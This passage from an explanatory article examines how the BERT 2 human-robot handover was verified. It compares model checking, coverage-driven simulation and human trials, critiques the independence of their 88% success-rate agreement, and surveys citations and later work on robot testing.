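Generators can also look for violations instead of aiming for coverage. *Vision Language Model-based Testing of Industrial Autonomous Mobile Robots* (Wu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) does this for a newer robot from PAL Robotics, the maker of TIAGo. A model that processes images and text generates human behaviour intended to make the robot break a given requirement. After each simulated run, the model revises the behaviour using measurements such as the smallest distance between the robot and the person. A similar measurement for BERT 2 could have been used to reward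 tests that brought the hand closer to the gripper, which a reward for covering plans does not do.

In the home-care results, all three methods found failures of all four requirements, and automata-based tests recorded the most failures for each. These results do not support the claim that BDI tests find the most violations.

| Requirement (50 tests per method) | Pseudorandom | Automata | BDI agents |
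|---|---|---|---|
| Bring food from the fridge to the table | 7 | 11 | 6 |
| Wait at the recharge station when idle | 7 | 16 | 7 |
| Stay below the speed limit | 11 | 19 | 8 |
| Don't stand still elsewhere for long | 36 | 46 | 38 |

These counts don't make automata the best method either, because many failures share a cause. A robot that hits the dog falls over and can't get up, so one collision can violate several requirements. The speed failures occurred because the control of the robot's base didn't enforce the limit. Every method exposed both problems, and the automata-based tests may just have caused more collisions.

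Araiza-Illan and colleagues acknowledged that two case studies with small programs were not enough and called for tests on industrial-sized code and richer interactions. They also generated every test before the simulation started. Such a test can make the person wait for a signal, but it can't choose a new action when the robot does something the model didn't predict. The team considered this suitable as long as the robot and its surroundings stay as modelled, but expected robots that learn to need tests generated during the run. *An Agency-Directed Approach to Test Generation for Simulation-based Autonomous Vehicle Verification* (2019) later took up that method for self-driving cars.

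## Trials on the real robot and the response of other researchers

The failures described so far all happened in a simulator, so they are evidence about BERT 2 only to the extent that the simulator behaves like the robot. Matt Webster, Clare Dixon and Michael Fisher of the University of Liverpool joined the Bristol team for a study that compared the two. It appeared as a preprint in August 2016 and in a journal in late 2019. The researchers examined the same handover using model checking, simulation with the CDV testbench, and trials with people. When the results differed, they looked for a mistake in a model, a requirement or a tool, corrected it and compared again. They called this method corroborative verification and validation.

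They mainly compared the share of handovers that succeeded, because a percentage can show differences between models that a pass or fail result would hide. They set a target of 95% for a factory and 60% for a research laboratory. The comparison covered only typical use, in which the person knows how the robot works and wants the handover to succeed.

### The handover success rate

The team wrote about 300 lines of code for PRISM, a model checker that calculates probabilities. They had no data on the sensors, so they assumed each reading would be right 95% of the time. PRISM calculated a success rate of 99.9995%. The modelled robot could keep reading its sensors for up to 100 seconds until all three readings were good, so a wrong reading only delayed the release. If the robot had read each sensor once, the same assumption would have given a success rate of 0.95³, or about 86%.

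In the simulator, 80 of 100 handovers succeeded. In the other 20, the object fell from the robot's hand while the robot was grasping or carrying it, a failure the team had not considered. They also had to rewrite the assertion monitor for a successful handover. It had started only when all three readings were good, so it would have missed anything that went wrong earlier.

The team then had the physical robot grasp and carry the object 100 times without a person, and it dropped the object three times. The simulator had exaggerated the problem, partly because the team had left properties such as weight and friction at their default values.

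Ten volunteers, eight of whom worked or studied in robotics, then did ten handovers each. Each volunteer first practised until three handovers in a row had succeeded, and seven had at least one failure during practice. In the trials, 88 of the 100 handovers succeeded. The robot dropped the object twice. In seven trials it did not detect the pressure of a person pulling gently, and in three the motion-tracking system briefly lost the object and so miscalculated where the hand was.

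The team used these results to correct both models. They gave the simulator more realistic physical properties and made its motion tracking misplace the object in 3.1% of readings. By trial and error, they also reduced the weakest simulated pull from 5 newtons to 1, so that the simulated robot missed about as many pulls as the real one. In 500 new simulations, 439 handovers (87.8%) succeeded.

When the team put the measured error rates into PRISM, the success rate stayed at almost 100% because the modelled robot could still try again. When they allowed only one reading per sensor in each handover, it fell to 90.0%. Adding dropped objects lowered it to 88.2%, and adding a rare software crash that had appeared in the simulator lowered it to 88.0%.

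### How independent the agreement is

Webster and colleagues give the average of the three final results as 87.9%, plus or minus 0.1. That range is far too narrow as a measure of uncertainty about the robot, because the team had fitted both models to the trials. The final PRISM result is simply the product of four rates:

0.929 (pressure detected) × 0.969 (location detected) × 0.98 (object not dropped) × 0.998 (no crash) = 0.880

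The first three rates come from the same 100 trials as the 88%, so their product was bound to be about 88% and is not an independent prediction.

The simulator's result is somewhat more informative, because the robot's real code and the simulated physics still had to produce the failures. But the team had adjusted the simulator to match how often each failure occurred, and they acknowledged that the close overall match made it look more accurate than it was. For example, the simulated robot missed the hand's location in 4.2% of handovers, compared with 3.1% in the trials, but dropped the object slightly less often. The close match was also partly luck, since even a perfect simulator would usually differ from a set of 100 trials by two or three percentage points. A stronger test would have been to predict the success rate for new volunteers or a different object before running the trials.

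The robot clearly met the laboratory target of 60%, but the conclusion that it missed the factory target is less secure than the paper suggests. If all 100 trials were independent, 88 successes would give a 95% interval from about 80% to 93%, which excludes the factory target. But two volunteers accounted for seven of the 12 failures. Treating the ten volunteers' scores as ten data points gives a rough interval from 78% to 98%, which includes the target.

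The team checked for effects of robotics experience and of practice during the trials, and found no significant ones. But with ten people, only large effects were likely to show up, and neither check tested whether individual volunteers differed.

Webster and colleagues accept that the trials alone would have given a similar success rate, but argue that agreement between the techniques adds confidence. The disagreements seem more useful, because they led the team to find that the PRISM model left out dropped objects, the simulator produced too many, and a monitor started too late.

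The larger number of simulations also exposed a fault that the trials did not. In one of the 500, the control program crashed because it could not connect to the motion planner in time and had no code for handling that error. If the fault's true frequency were one in 500, it would have only an 18% chance of appearing in 100 trials, so they would probably have missed it. The simulations took about 69 seconds each, so a laptop could run all 500 in under ten hours.

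The team noted that the simulation's computing load might have caused the crash, in which case it might never happen on the real robot. They still recommended adding ways to recover from such faults. The crash is good evidence for running many simulations, but not for using coverage to choose them, because the simulated person followed the same sequence of actions in all 500 tests.

### The other requirements

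The team did not repeat the comparison and correction for the remaining requirements. The table shows how often the robot met each requirement, out of the tests that triggered the requirement's monitor or allowed observers to judge it. For model checking, the table shows the calculated probability.

| Requirement | Trials with people | Simulation | Model checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Don't release if the person is not ready | no cases | 53 of 53 | 100% |
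| Release if the person is ready | 88 of 98 | 446 of 446 | 88.0% |
| Decide within the time limit | 93 of 93 | 499 of 500 | 100% |
| End in release, refusal or timeout | 93 of 93 | 499 of 500 | 99.8% |
| Don't close the gripper near the person | 25 of 25 | 500 of 500 | not in model |
| Start at restricted speed | 78 of 98 | 437 of 500 | not in model |
| Keep the hand below 250 mm/s within 10 cm of the person | 90 of 90 | no cases | not in model |

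The largest gap is that the trials couldn't test the requirement not to release the object to someone who isn't ready, because every volunteer was ready in every trial. The simulated person was always ready too. This requirement passed 53 times in simulation, which equals the 32 missed pressure readings plus the 21 missed location readings, so the passes were probably cases in which the robot wrongly refused a person who was ready. The monitor relied on the sensor readings, so it counted these refusals as correct.

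The 100% result from model checking adds little because the team assumed that a sensor never mistakes an unready person for a ready one. They based this assumption on the trials, where no such error had occurred, but everyone in the trials was ready, so the error couldn't have occurred. The study therefore provides almost no evidence about how often BERT 2 would let go of an object when a distracted person is about to drop it.

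The monitors relied on sensor readings, which also explains the perfect score in simulation for releasing the object to a person who is ready. In the trials, observers judged whether the person was ready from what they saw and from the video recordings, so they could count sensor errors as failures. The simulated result shows only that the control program acted correctly on the readings it received.

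The restricted-speed requirement is a better example of agreement between the trials and the simulations. The robot sometimes moved too fast when it reset at the start of a test, in 20 of 98 trials (20%) and 63 of 500 simulations (13%). (The paper's text gives 78 violations in the trials, but its table gives 78 passes and 20 failures.) The rates are not especially close, but the team had not tuned the simulator to match this failure. The simulator reproduced a real safety problem, and the team recommended a speed limit during the reset.

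The simulation did not match the real trials on the requirement about speed near the person. Volunteers came within 10 cm of the robot in at least 90 trials, but the simulated person never did in 500 tests. The simulator's success rate was almost exactly right, but it was wrong about how close people get to the robot, which matters for collisions. Webster and colleagues acknowledged that agreement on one requirement does not imply agreement on the others.

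### Citations and reuse

The journal article by Webster and colleagues has a respectable 62 citations in Scopus, a database of academic publications, according to the University of Bristol's page for the trial data. Other researchers appear to have made only modest use of the method itself. The team published its code and data, but there is no clear sign that an outside group has run the testbench on another robot. Reusing it would take some work because the team built it around BERT 2 and a 2014 version of ROS that lost support in 2019.

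Some of the attention came from researchers close to the project. The University of Manchester submitted the article by Webster and colleagues to the UK's 2021 research assessment with its own statement of the article's importance. In it, the university mentions three Cornell researchers' discussion of the work and credits the article with enabling collaboration in three national robotics hubs. The article acknowledges funding from three hubs, but this doesn't show that the article led to the collaboration.

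Two of the Cornell researchers, Hadas Kress-Gazit and Guy Hoffman, also worked with Eder to organise a week-long Dagstuhl seminar, *Verification and Synthesis of Human-Robot Interaction* (2019). The seminar led to an overview article, *Formalizing and Guaranteeing Human-Robot Interaction* (Kress-Gazit, Eder and colleagues, 2021), which cites the Bristol papers as examples of simulation-based testing and assertion monitors, and the BERT 2 trials in support of combining several techniques. *An Overview of Verification and Validation Challenges for Inspection Robots* (2021) also lists corroborative verification among the available techniques, but Webster, Dixon and Fisher were among its authors.

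*Before Autonomy Takes Control* (Chur, Santos de Moura and colleagues, 2026), a more independent source, reviews 247 papers on robot testing. It cites one Bristol paper for the advantages of simulation and another for the use of BDI agents, each in a sentence or less. It identifies 21 papers on deriving tests from models, but almost none on deriving them from the structure of the code. It also finds that robot testing is often ad hoc and coverage criteria are often incomplete or absent. Model-based testing, one part of the Bristol approach, is thus fairly common in robotics research, but measuring coverage and using it to choose further tests is not.

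The review by Chur and colleagues may understate the use of coverage. They report finding no papers on statement testing in robotics, although the Bristol team had measured code coverage. The review's statement testing category covers tests designed to execute every statement, so it can leave out work that measures code coverage but derives its tests in another way.

There is also little evidence of industrial use. Araujo, Mousavi and Varshosaz (2023) reviewed 195 studies in *Testing, Validation, and Verification of Robotic and Autonomous Systems*. According to Chur and colleagues' summary, most of the research relied on formal models and generic measures of test adequacy, and industrial evidence was lacking. Companies may use coverage without publishing about it, so these reviews can't show how common it is in practice.

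### Objections and later work

*Formal Specification and Verification of Autonomous Robotic Systems* (2018), a survey that Dixon and Fisher co-wrote, raises the general objection that testing and simulation alone are not enough to show that a robot is correct. The Bristol team agreed and combined both with formal verification from the start of its project. In the BERT 2 study, model checking gave the least accurate first estimate of the success rate, which shows why a proof also needs checking against tests.

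Chur and colleagues point out that most robot testing exercises the whole system at once, so when a test fails it can be hard to tell which part caused the failure. They recommend more tests of individual components earlier in development. The 2016 simulations had this problem, as the cause of a collision remained unclear. In the trials with people, however, the team used videos and sensor logs to identify the cause of all 12 failed handovers.

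Modelling people is probably the harder problem. Kress-Gazit and colleagues point out that no model of a typical person exists, and that people become less cautious with machines as they get used to them. Ten short trials with each volunteer couldn't show that change. Webster and colleagues presented their results as valid only for trained, cooperative people. That is a fair answer for the success rate, but a safety case for BERT 2 would also have to cover careless or distracted people.

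Hollander was more optimistic about CDV. In the January 2016 Foretellix post *The bigger picture of verifying autonomous robots*, Hollander expected CDV to be "the main vehicle" for verifying robots that assist people, with formal methods in a supporting role, but called this an intuition and the field "still fairly immature". Hollander is not a neutral judge, having co-founded Foretellix, which sells coverage-based testing tools for automated driving.

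The post also identified a difficulty that the BERT 2 trials later illustrated. A robot acting under uncertainty can make a reasonable decision and still get a bad result by chance, so one bad result doesn't prove that the program is wrong. A target such as 95% success allows for this, but a monitor that marks each test as a pass or a fail does not. Because a program can meet an average target and still have a rare, dangerous failure, a robot like BERT 2 needs both the target and the monitor.

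The clearest continuation of the Bristol work came from Eder's own group, which applied the method to testing driverless cars. *An Agency-Directed Approach to Test Generation for Simulation-based Autonomous Vehicle Verification* presents CDV as a way to explore many road layouts, weather conditions and kinds of road user in simulation. It compares agent-based tests with pseudorandom ones, as the group had done for the table-assembly task, and describes automatic test generation as an even bigger challenge for vehicles than for chips.

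Researchers elsewhere have continued to work on related ideas, as in the York group's 2025 drone tests. *RoboVAST* (2026) automates scenario-based validation of robots on a large scale and cites research on testing autonomous vehicles with varied scenarios. Both share aims with CDV, but neither is evidence that other groups adopted the Bristol testbench.
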